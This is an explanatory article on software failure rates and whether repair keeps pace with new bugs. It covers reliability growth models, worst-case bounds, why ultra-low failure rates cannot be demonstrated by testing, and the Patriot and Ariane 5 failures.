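# Software failure rates over time, and whether repair keeps pace with the discovery of new bugs

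## What is a software failure rate, and what would it mean for repair to keep pace?

Software reliability is the branch of engineering that studies how often programs do the wrong thing in use. Nearly every program of any size reaches its users with mistakes in it. Developers learn of some of them from complaints, crashes and their own testing, and release fixes, but they also add features, which bring new mistakes. This can go on for decades. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) dates mathematical models of the process to the early 1970s. Most of these models concern whether a program that people use and repair for long enough becomes dependable, or whether new mistakes, and new ways of running into old ones, arrive as fast as the repairs.

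### Faults, failures and rates

Suppose a calendar app times each reminder by counting hours forward from the moment the user enters the appointment. This works unless the clocks change before the reminder is due. The reminder then comes an hour late in spring, when a day loses an hour, and an hour early in autumn, when a day gains one. The flawed calculation is a fault, or bug, which is a defect that makes a system behave wrongly under some conditions. Each mistimed reminder is a failure, an occasion on which the system does the wrong thing in use. This one fault causes thousands of failures in the days after a clock change and hardly any in July.

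The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. They call a fault dormant while it produces no error, so the calendar's fault is dormant as long as no reminder spans a clock change. In their terms, a system also fails if it follows a written specification that is wrong. The calendar would therefore fail even if its design document had told the programmers to count hours, because the reminders would still come at the wrong time. Kan points out in *Software Quality Metrics Overview* that faults and failures do not match one to one, since one fault can cause several failures, and some faults stay hidden until the software has run for a long time in a particular scenario.

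A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as per hour, per mile or per request. If the calendar sends 100 million reminders in a year and 4,000 of them fail, its failure rate is 40 per million reminders. Safety-critical software must have a far lower rate. Kan cites a requirement that certain catastrophic failures in civil airliners have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour.

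A software failure rate describes a program together with a way of using it. Software does not wear out, and the US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) treats software problems as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same result every time. The randomness comes from the inputs. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) treats the inputs at each moment as a random draw from the program's operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions that occur in use and how often each occurs. For the calendar, the profile includes how far ahead people enter appointments, how often they travel, and whether they live somewhere that changes its clocks. A user who never leaves Japan, which has no clock change, will never encounter the fault. The same code can therefore be reliable for one group of people and unreliable for another.

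The operational profile is a poor guide to the danger of a vulnerability, which is a fault that an attacker can use to break a system's security. Suppose the calendar accepts invitations from strangers, and an invitation with an enormously long title overwrites part of the phone's memory. Ordinary people never send such titles, so the failure rate from this fault is close to zero until somebody who knows about it starts sending them on purpose.

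A patch is a change that developers send out to correct a fault in software they have already released. The backlog is the set of faults they know of but have not yet fixed. TL 9000's *Problem Report Backlog Management*, a measurement from a telecommunications quality standard, defines the backlog somewhat more narrowly, as open problem reports with a resolution in progress. This would exclude a report that no one is working on.

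This vocabulary was developed for programs that people write as explicit rules. For a machine-learned system, engineers write a general-purpose program containing a very large number of adjustable numbers and show it examples. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers to bring the program's outputs closer to the wanted ones. The definition of a failure still applies, because it refers only to what the system does. The fault is harder to identify, because the behaviour is determined by the numbers and there is usually no line of code to correct. Repair often means more training.

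### The bookkeeping of bugs

Two quantities need separate accounts. The stock is every fault in the program, whether or not anyone knows of it. The backlog is the known and unrepaired part of the stock. Over any period:

- change in stock = faults added with new code + faults added by bad fixes − faults removed
- change in backlog = faults discovered − faults repaired

A bad fix is a repair that does not remove the fault or adds a new one. According to the National Research Council, bad fixes are the reason reliability often fails to improve steadily during development.

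New code keeps arriving because most work on released software adapts or extends it. Bernstein, in *The Maintenance of Software Products*, reports surveys in which this work took 75% of maintenance effort and cost, and correcting or preventing faults took the other 25%. Avižienis and colleagues accordingly treat maintenance as a development process, in which all the same kinds of mistakes can occur as in the original development.

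The number of faults new code adds depends on how much code there is as well as how good it is, so a team can lower its defect rate with every release and still add more faults each time. Kan gives the example of a hypothetical product whose first release has 50,000 lines and 2 defects per thousand lines, or 100 defects. The second release adds or changes 20,000 lines at 1.8 defects per thousand, which adds 36 more. The third adds or changes 30,000 lines. At 1.8 per thousand it would add 54 defects, and to keep the number at 36 the programmers would have to cut their rate by a third, to 1.2.

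Suppose, using invented numbers, that the calendar app starts a year with 1,000 faults, none of them known. During the year people find 300 faults and the makers fix 250 of them. Every fix removes its fault, but 15% of the fixes each add a new one. New features add another 200. The stock of faults changes by 200 + 37.5 − 250, so it falls by 12.5, from 1,000 to 987.5. The backlog of known, unfixed faults grows by 50.

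The margin is thin. If F is the number of fixes, b the average number of faults that each fix adds, and N the number of faults that come with new code, the stock falls only when F × (1 − b) is larger than N. With 250 fixes and 200 new faults, break-even comes at b = 20%. A few variations on the same year, each with 200 faults from new code, show which numbers move which account:

| Variation | Found | Fixed | Fixes that add a fault | Change in stock | Change in backlog |
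| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 300 | 250 | 15% | −12.5 | +50 |
| Worse repairs | 300 | 250 | 25% | +12.5 | +50 |
| Three times the discoveries | 900 | 250 | 15% | −12.5 | +650 |
| Few discoveries, all fixed | 100 | 100 | 15% | +115 | 0 |

The formula for the stock leaves out discovery because finding a fault does not remove it. If discoveries triple and the repair crew stays the same, the program has as many faults as before, but the backlog is 600 longer. In the last row, the makers fix every fault they hear about, so their list is empty at the end of the year, but the program has gained 115 faults.

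A growing backlog can even be mildly good news. In the original example, the number of unknown faults falls from 1,000 to 937.5, and somebody could now at least fix the 50 on the list. In practice, makers can count their backlog, but nobody knows how many faults remain undiscovered, so the starting figure of 1,000 is the one number in the example that no real company would have.

### Three things that "keeping pace" can mean

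Someone who says that repair is keeping pace might mean that the backlog has stopped growing, that the failure rate per use is falling, or that the total number of failures is falling. Almost any combination of these claims can be true while the rest are false.

The backlog is the easiest to track. A common measure, given by Bernstein, is the number of problems closed in a period divided by the number that arrived, times 100. The calendar's makers score 83, and any score under 100 means that the list is getting longer. The score doesn't reflect the length of the list, so a team with thousands of old reports can score 100 every month by closing as many as come in. It also gives a trivial report the same weight as a serious one. TL 9000 measures the percentage of problem reports addressed in a month, and its description equates a higher score with better quality as users experience it. That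 seems to hold only if the reports that the team closes are about things that users run into, and a team under pressure to raise its score has some reason to close the easy ones first.

The failure rate depends on which faults the makers remove. Each fault adds a small chance of failure to every use. Kan calls this chance the size of the bug, and the sizes can be very unequal. Suppose ten of the calendar's 1,000 faults cause 30 of its 40 failures per million reminders. Fixing those ten cuts the failure rate by three quarters but the stock of faults by only 1%. The other 240 repairs of the year might barely lower the failure rate. Kan notes that the defects with the highest failure rates usually come to light early, because people keep hitting them. Reliability growth is the fall in the failure rate as makers find and remove faults, and its speed depends heavily on how unequal the faults are.

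Total failures are the failure rate multiplied by the amount of use, so they can rise even when the rate falls. Suppose the year's repairs lower the calendar app's failure rate from 40 per million reminders to 25, but the app becomes more popular and sends 200 million reminders instead of 100 million. Failures rise from 4,000 to 5,000. Each user is better off than a year ago, but the support desk has more complaints to answer and the engineers' list is 50 items longer.

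The failure rate can also rise while the backlog stays flat. Suppose the makers fix every reported fault, and then an airline adopts the calendar for crews who cross several time zones a day. The failure rate may jump although nobody has changed the code. Lyu lists abrupt changes in usage and incorrect modifications as the ways software can become less reliable. Or suppose a bad update raises the rate from 40 to 50 per million and many users leave, so that the app sends only 60 million reminders. Total failures drop from 4,000 to 3,000 even though the product is worse.

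Kan describes a version of this problem that arises because many companies track customer problems per user-month, which divides all reported problems by the number of licences in force. When sales are growing fast, the figure can look "extraordinarily good", and companies feel less pressure to reduce problems. Kan recommends tracking the total as well, though he concedes that a company with rising sales may not be able to stop it from rising. This concession is reasonable, because a growing product's failure rate can fall for years while its total number of failures rises. The rate for their own kind of use matters to people deciding whether to rely on a program, while the total matters to someone measuring the harm it does to all its users.

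### Why bug counts are poor evidence

Most public figures about software quality are counts of reported or repaired bugs, which do not directly measure the failure rate or total failures. They are a weak guide even to the number of faults, because they also rise when more people use a program or search it for bugs.

In *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality*, Herraiz, Shihab and colleagues (2011) compared the popularity of packages in Debian, a large free collection of software, with the number of defects people had reported in each. They measured popularity using data from volunteers' machines, which report what they have installed. The rank correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly. Popular packages had anything from few reports to many, while unpopular packages always had few. Popularity therefore seems to limit how many defects get reported,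 as one would expect if faults need users to expose them. Popular packages may also be larger and contain more faults, which the correlation cannot rule out. Still, a short list of reports for a program that hardly anyone runs is weak evidence of its quality.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) is an extreme recent example of how searching affects bug counts. It describes how Firefox engineers used AI models to search the browser's code. According to the programmer Simon Willison's transcription of their chart, Firefox shipped between 17 and 31 security fixes a month in 2025. It shipped 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, which is more than in the whole of 2025 (258). The increase came from the search, not from a sudden decline in Firefox's quality. Among the bugs that Mozilla describes, one was 15 years old and another 20, so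 both were already in the browser when the monthly counts were low. And since the chart counts fixes, the April peak is the month in which Mozilla removed the most security bugs.

Bug counts also depend on how bugs are grouped and recorded. Firefox 150 fixed 316 internally discovered bugs under three entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and one entry covered 154 of them. Mozilla adds that some other browser makers create no entries for bugs they find themselves, so differences in entry counts between browsers partly reflect how each maker records its bugs. Reports can also be wrong. Mozilla says that until shortly before this, most AI-written security reports to open-source projects were plausible-looking rubbish.

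A higher fault count can even coincide with fewer failures for customers. *Interval Quality* (Mockus and Weiss, 2008) estimated, for six releases of a large telecommunications system, the probability that a customer would see a failure within a set time after release. Releases with more defects for their size tended to have a lower probability of failure. Six releases of one product cannot establish a general rule, and the company was adjusting how fast it rolled out each release and how many people it assigned to urgent repairs, which may account for much of the pattern. That possibility is also a reason to be cautious about fault counts, since a maker can change what customers experience without changing how many faults the code contains.

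Measuring a failure rate properly requires a record of use as well as a record of failures. Musa and Ackerman proposed building meters into products to count commands or transactions, and having customers send in the readings with their failure reports, including reports of minor failures. Calendar time is a bad substitute, because a program that fails half as often per month may only be running half as much. Kan explains that commercial developers seldom measure failure rates because recording when each failure happens is expensive, the data must be accurate to be useful, and a general-purpose program has no typical user whose failure rate could represent everyone's. Defect counts are cheaper to collect, and they help a company estimate how much repair work is coming.

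## How fast does the failure rate fall if every bug found is fixed?

Failure rates are expensive to measure, so engineers have long tried to predict them from a program's early failures. They usually start from a simplified case in which people keep using the program in the same way, the makers add no new code, and each failure is immediately followed by a repair that removes one fault and adds none. No real project works like this, but it shows roughly how much a program could improve if nothing interfered with repair.

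### Four models of reliability growth

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest models in 1972. It assumes that the program starts with N faults and that every fault causes failures at the same rate, φ, so the failure rate after i repairs is φ × (N − i). Suppose a program has 100 faults, each of which would cause one failure per 10,000 hours of use. The mean time to failure, or average wait for the next failure, is one divided by the failure rate, so it starts at 100 hours. It rises to 200 hours after 50 repairs and 10,000 hours after 99. The hundredth repair removes the last fault, and the failure rate falls to zero.

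In 1979 Goel and Okumoto replaced this staircase with a smooth curve. In their model, the expected number of failures by time t is a × (1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the number of failures that would occur if testing went on forever and b is the rate at which each fault causes a failure. The failure rate is the slope of the curve, a × b × e^(−bt). With b = 1/10,000 per hour, the failure rate halves about every 6,900 hours.

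In Musa and Okumoto's 1984 model, each repair lowers the failure rate by a fixed percentage, so early repairs reduce it more than late ones. After m failures the rate is λ₀ × e^(−θm), where λ₀ is the starting rate and θ sets the size of the reduction. After time t it is λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt), which is close to 1/(θt) when t is large. The program never runs out of faults, but each takes longer on average to appear than the one before.

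Bev Littlewood, a statistician at City University in London, modeled the differences between faults by giving each one its own failure rate. The rates come from a gamma distribution, which can describe values that are close together or far apart. A fault that has survived t hours of use then has an expected rate of α/(c + t), where α and c describe the original spread of rates. The program's failure rate is this figure times the number of faults left. It falls partly because there are fewer faults and partly because the remaining ones tend to have low rates. In Littlewood's model, the program's failure rate therefore falls during a long run without failures even though nobody has repaired anything, whereas in Jelinski and Moranda's model only a repair changes the rate.

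The table compares the mean time to failure under three of these models for an invented program that starts with one failure per 100 hours. The equal-faults column uses the figures above, the logarithmic column sets θ at 0.02, and the Littlewood column starts with 100 faults, α = 1 and c = 10,000 hours.

| Hours of use | Equal faults (Goel–Okumoto) | Unequal faults (Littlewood) | Logarithmic (Musa–Okumoto) |
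| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 10,000 | 272 hours | 400 hours | 300 hours |
| 100,000 | 2.2 million hours | 12,100 hours | 2,100 hours |

The three forecasts are so close at 10,000 hours that it would be hard to distinguish them using data from a few dozen failures, but at 100,000 hours the most optimistic forecast is about a thousand times the least optimistic.

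Experiments provide evidence against the assumption that all faults contribute equally to the failure rate. *Software reliability* reports an experiment that ran a program repeatedly with independently generated inputs. The failure rates of individual faults varied widely, which the report says invalidates many popular models. The logarithm of the program's failure rate fell almost linearly as the number of corrected errors rose, which is the pattern Musa and Okumoto's model assumes.

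Growth models have a mixed record on real projects. The National Research Council describes 17 classical models and judges that growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software still in development. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, are more hopeful about modest levels of reliability, though they accept that no model is trustworthy everywhere and that nobody can pick the right one in advance. They suggest running many models on a product's own failure data and relying on those that have predicted its later failures well. This works only while the program's use stays similar.

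*Software Defect Discovery and Resolution Modeling incorporating Severity* (Nafreen, Shi and Fiondella, 2024) compares six models fitted to a NASA project's defect records. The best model, in which discovery starts slowly, speeds up and then tails off, did better than the older Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models. The records contained dates but no measure of testing effort, so discovery may have started slowly only because testers were doing less at the beginning.

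### What IBM's failure records showed

The best-known data on unequal faults come from Edward Adams, who in 1984 published a study of nine of IBM's most widely used products. He worked from several years of failure reports and sorted the faults by how often each would cause a failure for a single user. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce his figures, averaged here over the nine products:

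| Average time for one user to meet a given fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two groups of faults that cause failures most often contain 1.4% of the faults and account for 53.7% of the failures, while the two that cause failures least often contain 61.6% of the faults and account for 2.9% of the failures. The distribution was very similar in all the products, which included an operating system and a database. The group with the rarest failures made up 31.2% to 34.3% of the faults in each product.

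A rate as low as one failure in 5,000 years has to come from the pooled experience of many installations. Someone who runs the software for ten years has about a 0.2% chance of meeting any particular fault in the rarest group, but 10,000 customers together would meet it about twice a year. A maker can therefore receive steady reports of faults that almost none of its customers will ever see.

Adams found that preventive patching, in which users install fixes for faults that have not yet troubled them, gets most of its benefit from removing a small number of high-rate faults. People find these faults early in the software's life. Preparing, distributing and installing fixes costs money, and the fixes can introduce new mistakes. He therefore thought that once the code has had hundreds of months of use, the typical user would do better to leave most newly found faults alone and install a fix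 only after running into the problem.

The reasoning seems sound for accidental failures, though not for vulnerabilities, which attackers trigger on purpose.

Cobb and Mills applied the same figures to testing. Tests that aim to cover every path through the code are as likely to find a fault that rarely causes failures as one that often does, so most of the repair effort goes to faults that hardly affect users. Tests drawn at random from the operational profile find faults in proportion to how often they cause failures in use. Cobb and Mills were promoting a development method built around such tests, but their argument depends only on the spread of failure rates in Adams's table.

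Adams's exact proportions probably do not carry over to all software. Miranskyy, Davison and Reesor (2011), in *Metrics of Risk Associated with Defects Rediscovery*, examined how often customers rediscovered known defects in four releases of a large business product. In some datasets studied earlier, a few defects accounted for very many rediscoveries, but such extreme cases were rare in others. None of the standard curves used in that earlier research fitted the new data adequately, so Miranskyy and colleagues introduced a more flexible one that allows for extreme cases.

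### A worst case that needs no failure data

Forecasts depend heavily on the spread of fault rates, which is unknown, so a guarantee that holds for any spread would be useful. Bishop and Bloomfield derived one in a few lines in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996).

Suppose a fault causes failures at rate r and is removed the first time it causes one. The chance that it remains after t hours of use is e^(−rt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is r × e^(−rt). This is small when r is large, because the fault has almost certainly been removed, and when r is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. The derivative with respect to r is e^(−rt) × (1 − rt), which is zero when r = 1/t. The expected contribution is therefore greatest for a fault that causes a failure every t hours on average, and that maximum is 1/(et),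 where e is about 2.718. It follows that N faults together contribute at most N/(et).

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the failure rate is at most 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or 0.00368 per hour, so the mean time to failure is at least about 272 hours. The equal-faults figure in the first table matches this limit because every fault there had a rate of one per 10,000 hours, which gives the highest possible failure rate after 10,000 hours of use. If the faults were ten times as frequent, nearly all of them would have been fixed by then, and if they were ten times as rare, they would cause about a quarter as many failures.

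The bound requires an estimate of N but no failure records. It also shows how much writing code with fewer faults helps, since halving N doubles the guaranteed mean time to failure. If users must experience d failures from each fault before developers can diagnose it, the guaranteed mean time to failure is divided by d.

The guaranteed bound is pessimistic for software whose fault rates vary as much as IBM's did. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the bound is about 4.2 times the true failure rate. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, obtains a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the logarithms of fault rates follow a bell curve, which they argue arises from the way programs branch.

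The original bound, which guarantees a minimum mean time to failure, has been checked against several sets of records. In a laboratory experiment with three programs and 31 distinct faults, most of the times to failure were above the minimum. The one point far below it came from a fault that a repair had introduced. For a telephone switching system in the field, the mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the minimum, but it dropped when the company installed switches at new sites, where different use exposed different faults. In one of two older datasets, reliability repeatedly fell below the minimum before settling near it.

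These comparisons are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its use as a forecast. For the laboratory programs, Bishop and Bloomfield set N to the number of faults already known from the experiment. For the other systems, they assumed it was 1.5 times the number of faults found. An engineer who wanted the guarantee on release day would have to estimate N without either figure.

### Why mature software improves slowly

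The bound limits how high the failure rate could be after t hours. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, argue that the failure rate of a large system actually follows a curve of the same shape, k/t, over a wide range of t. The constant k depends on the quality of the program and how wide a range of inputs it receives. On this curve, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate requires ten times as much total use.

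They derive this with mathematics from thermodynamics, but there is a simpler explanation. After t hours, the faults that cause failures much more often than once per t hours have mostly been fixed, and much rarer faults contribute little. Nearly all remaining failures therefore come from faults with rates near 1/t. If each tenfold band of rates contains about the same number of faults, the number with rates near 1/t stays about the same as t grows, and each contributes roughly 1/t to the failure rate. The total is therefore proportional to 1/t, although each fault's chance of survival falls exponentially.

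Suppose that 100 faults are spaced evenly over five powers of ten in this way, with 20 in each. Then k is about 8.7, and after 10,000 hours the mean time to failure is about 1,150 hours. Fixing the roughly 20 faults found over the next 90,000 hours cuts the failure rate by nine tenths, even though many of the original faults remain.

Brady and colleagues call this growth as poor as possible, while Bishop and Bloomfield treat an even spread of rates as their favourable case. Both descriptions are fair, because an even spread keeps k well below the worst-case value of N/e (about 37 for 100 faults) but also prevents the failure rate from ever falling exponentially, as it eventually would if all faults had the same rate.

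In the 1/t model, rarely used parts of a program contribute as much to its failure rate as heavily used parts of the same initial quality. Faults in rarely used code have fewer chances to cause failures, but for the same reason they stay in the program longer, and the two effects cancel.

Adams's table only partly fits the law. If the distribution of rates were perfectly even, every row would show an equal share of faults. The two rarest groups have similar shares, 33.4% and 28.2%, but the shares shrink quickly as faults become more frequent. Brady and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe a distribution that is steeper at high rates and flattens into the even one at low rates. On the steeper part, their formulas imply that the failure rate falls only as one over the square root of t.

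Littlewood and Strigini appear to show this slower phase when they apply a growth model to test data from a command and control system, a program for directing military operations. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, while the estimated mean time to failure rose only from 289 to 1,054. That is about a 3.6-fold improvement, close to the 3.4-fold improvement a square-root law would predict. Such slow progress cannot last forever if the number of faults is finite, because under the N/(et) bound the failure rate must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/t. For the bound to hold here, the program would have to have started with at least 190 faults. It seems best to treat 1/t as a reasonable approximation for mature systems and only the bound as proved.

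### Why total failures may not fall

Because t counts hours of use, a program running on a million machines accumulates a million hours every hour and moves along the curve much faster than one that few people use. Its users also have more chances to encounter a fault.

If a program's failure rate per unit of use is k/U, where U is its total use to date, and U grows exponentially at g × U per year, then the program has (k/U) × (g × U) = k × g failures per year. U cancels, so the number of failures is the same every year.

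Suppose k = 1,000 and a program already has a million hours of use. If cumulative use doubles every year, the program fails about 693 times in the first year, over a million hours of use. It fails 693 times in the second year over two million hours, and 693 times in the third over four million. The failure rate halves every year, but the support desk receives about the same number of complaints each year. If people instead used the program for a steady million hours a year, yearly failures would fall from 693 to 405 and then to 288. If cumulative use grew faster than exponentially, yearly failures would rise.

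In this simplified case each failure exposes a new fault, so exponential growth in use brings a constant number of discoveries a year, and a repair team of fixed size could keep its backlog level indefinitely. Delays in issuing patches change the result little. If use doubles yearly and each fix takes a month to arrive, a newly found fault would cause on average only about 0.06 further failures before its removal, because the faults still being found by then rarely cause failures.

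### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

Slow improvement may be good enough for a calendar app, but civil aviation requires aircraft controls to have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a system that just meets this requirement would have about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft may carry many such systems.

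Showing by testing that software meets this standard would take impractically long. If the failure rate is r per hour, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−rt). To be 95% confident that r is below one failure in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand. Even for a program known to contain at most one fault, the N/(et) bound would fall to one failure in a billion hours only after about 370 million hours of use.

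Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software, and that reliability growth models still require enormous amounts of testing. They also rejected a popular alternative, in which separate teams write several versions of a program so that one version can compensate when another fails. The reliability calculation for this approach works only if the versions fail independently, and demonstrating independence at such low failure rates would be just as hard.

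Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same view of testing and growth models. They stress that better models would not help, because the problem is a shortage of information. Repairs make the shortage worse, because engineers can rely on failure-free hours from before a fix only if they are confident that the fix added nothing dangerous, and gaining that confidence takes another long run.

According to a NASA page that Butler maintained, developers of life-critical systems should use formal methods because a failure rate of one in a billion is too low to measure. Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a design or program meets its specification. A proof can cover inputs that testers would never have time to try, but it cannot show that the specification is right.

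Other engineers defend measuring reliability when the targets are less extreme. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, combined reliability predictions with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing, and argued that this increased trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, maintains that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He focuses on safety rules that require risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and argues that a team that follows a development standard but never measures reliability may miss chances to reduce risk.

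Neither argument really contradicts the 1993 papers. Littlewood and Strigini say that accurate predictions are often possible at modest levels of reliability, and Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that have scientific support "relatively modest". A few thousand hours of realistic testing can support a claim of one failure in a thousand hours, but a claim of one failure in a billion hours has to rest mainly on evidence other than failure counts.

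## What happens when software is used in ways nobody anticipated?

When people keep using a program in the same way, its failure rate falls as developers fix the faults users run into. But users only run into the faults that their own way of working exposes, so the improvement may not carry over when people use the program differently.

### How a new profile changes the failure rate

Since the same inputs always give the same result, one can imagine dividing all possible inputs into those that a program handles correctly and those on which it fails. The failure rate per use is the sum, over the failing inputs, of how often each occurs:

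- failure rate = Σ p(x), over every input x on which the program fails

Here p(x) is the share of uses in which input x occurs. Repairs reduce the number of inputs that cause failures. A new operational profile changes how often each input occurs, but the same inputs still fail.

If no input becomes more than R times as common as before, every term in the sum is at most R times its old value, so the failure rate is at most R times the old rate. This holds even if nobody knows which inputs fail. But R exists only if every failing input in the new profile also occurred in the old one. If p(x) was zero, no multiple of it equals the new frequency, and years of good service are no evidence about x, so the program might fail every time x occurs.

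Suppose the airline crews who adopt the calendar app account for 20% of its reminders. In these new settings it fails once per 1,000 reminders, while in the old ones it fails once per 100,000. In every million reminders:

- the new settings cause 200,000 × 1/1,000 = 200 failures
- the old settings cause 800,000 × 1/100,000 = 8 failures

The new settings therefore cause about 96% of the failures, and the overall failure rate is about 21 times what it was. If the makers removed every fault that affects their established users, the rate would fall by only 4%. Even if the new settings made up 1% of use, they would still cause about half of all failures. A driverless-car company that opens in one new city could have the same problem.

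Repair can then bring the failure rate down again, but slowly. If the rate in the new settings falls in inverse proportion to use, as it roughly does in mature systems, then getting from one failure per 1,000 to one per 100,000 takes a hundred times as much use as those settings have had so far. The software's long use in the old settings does not count towards this.

Engineers who test safety systems face this problem before release, because they have to guess how the system will be used. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, study systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. They treat the probability of failure as a weighted average over classes of incident. They show that the upper limit on this probability that failure-free tests can support grows with the largest ratio of a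 class's real frequency to its share of the tests.

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about one demand in 1,000. Only six of those tests came from the rarest class. If that class turns out to make up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, its share is 51 times larger, and the limit rises by the same factor to about one in 20. (An exact calculation gives one in 25.) Six successes are weak evidence that the system handles that class reliably, and the other 2,994 tests covered different kinds of incident. Passing another 300 tests of the rare class would bring the limit down to a little over twice its original value. Passing another 300 in each of the five classes would restore the original limit for any shift in which no class gains more than ten percentage points. This takes only 1,500 extra tests, but it covers only classes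 that somebody has thought to list.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, applies similar reasoning to the parts of a program. Suppose a short program splits into two branches of equal length. If testers send 99% of runs down one branch and users later use both equally, the worst-case bound on the failure rate rises about 17-fold. If the testers had divided their runs evenly, no later shift between the branches would have changed the bound. Bishop calls this "fair" testing and concedes that loops and shared subroutines prevent it in most real programs.

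The method also assumes that a faulty line fails in proportion to how often it runs. Bishop points out that this assumption does not hold when the line runs as often as before but receives different values. This happened in two of the best-documented software accidents.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to the battery's clock.

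The designers built the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. They expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries generally stayed in permanent positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

A Patriot radar predicts where a target will appear next and processes signals only from that region, called the range gate. The prediction used the time since the computer started, which the clock counted in tenths of a second. The computer's 24-bit registers could not convert this count precisely, and the error grew as the count did. GAO gives these figures for the resulting shift:

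| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the Patriot's range gate would have shifted far enough to miss a Scud. The shift is proportional to both running time and target speed, so a Mach 2 aircraft would need about 50 hours to produce the same shift in metres. A battery that shut down to move every few hours would never have come near either figure. The system failed because it ran for longer than assumed, and faster targets made it fail sooner.

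The Army already knew about the fault. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On February 11 their data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long. They still released a correction on February 16, but they did not work out when the error would make the system useless. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

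The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, a day too late. The Seattle Times' *Patriot missiles tragic failure might have been averted* (1991) cites Army documents that date the tape's arrival in Saudi Arabia to February 24. Both dates can be right if the tape took two days to cross the country. Either way, finding and fixing the fault had taken less than a week, and the fault killed people because the fix had not reached the machine.

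*Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who developed the system. That disconnect seems to explain the wrong guess about how long the system would run, which a few calls to the batteries could have corrected. It explains the repair less well, since the developers learned of the fault from users and fixed it within five days. The study also accepts that operators closely involved in development may still not foresee every use.

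### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on June 4, 1996. Its two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, ran software almost unchanged from the successful Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, reconstructs what the software did.

The code that failed aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The developers kept it anyway, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

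This code converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The number grew too large, the conversion caused an error, and the unit shut itself down.

Years before, engineers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For the velocity variable, this reasoning held on Ariane 4's trajectory but not on Ariane 5's. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. Simulations of the whole flight did use the new trajectory, but they replaced the real units with a software model.

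The backup ran the same program and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error. That makes sense for a random hardware fault, when a working backup can take over, but here it shut down two working units. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the second unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

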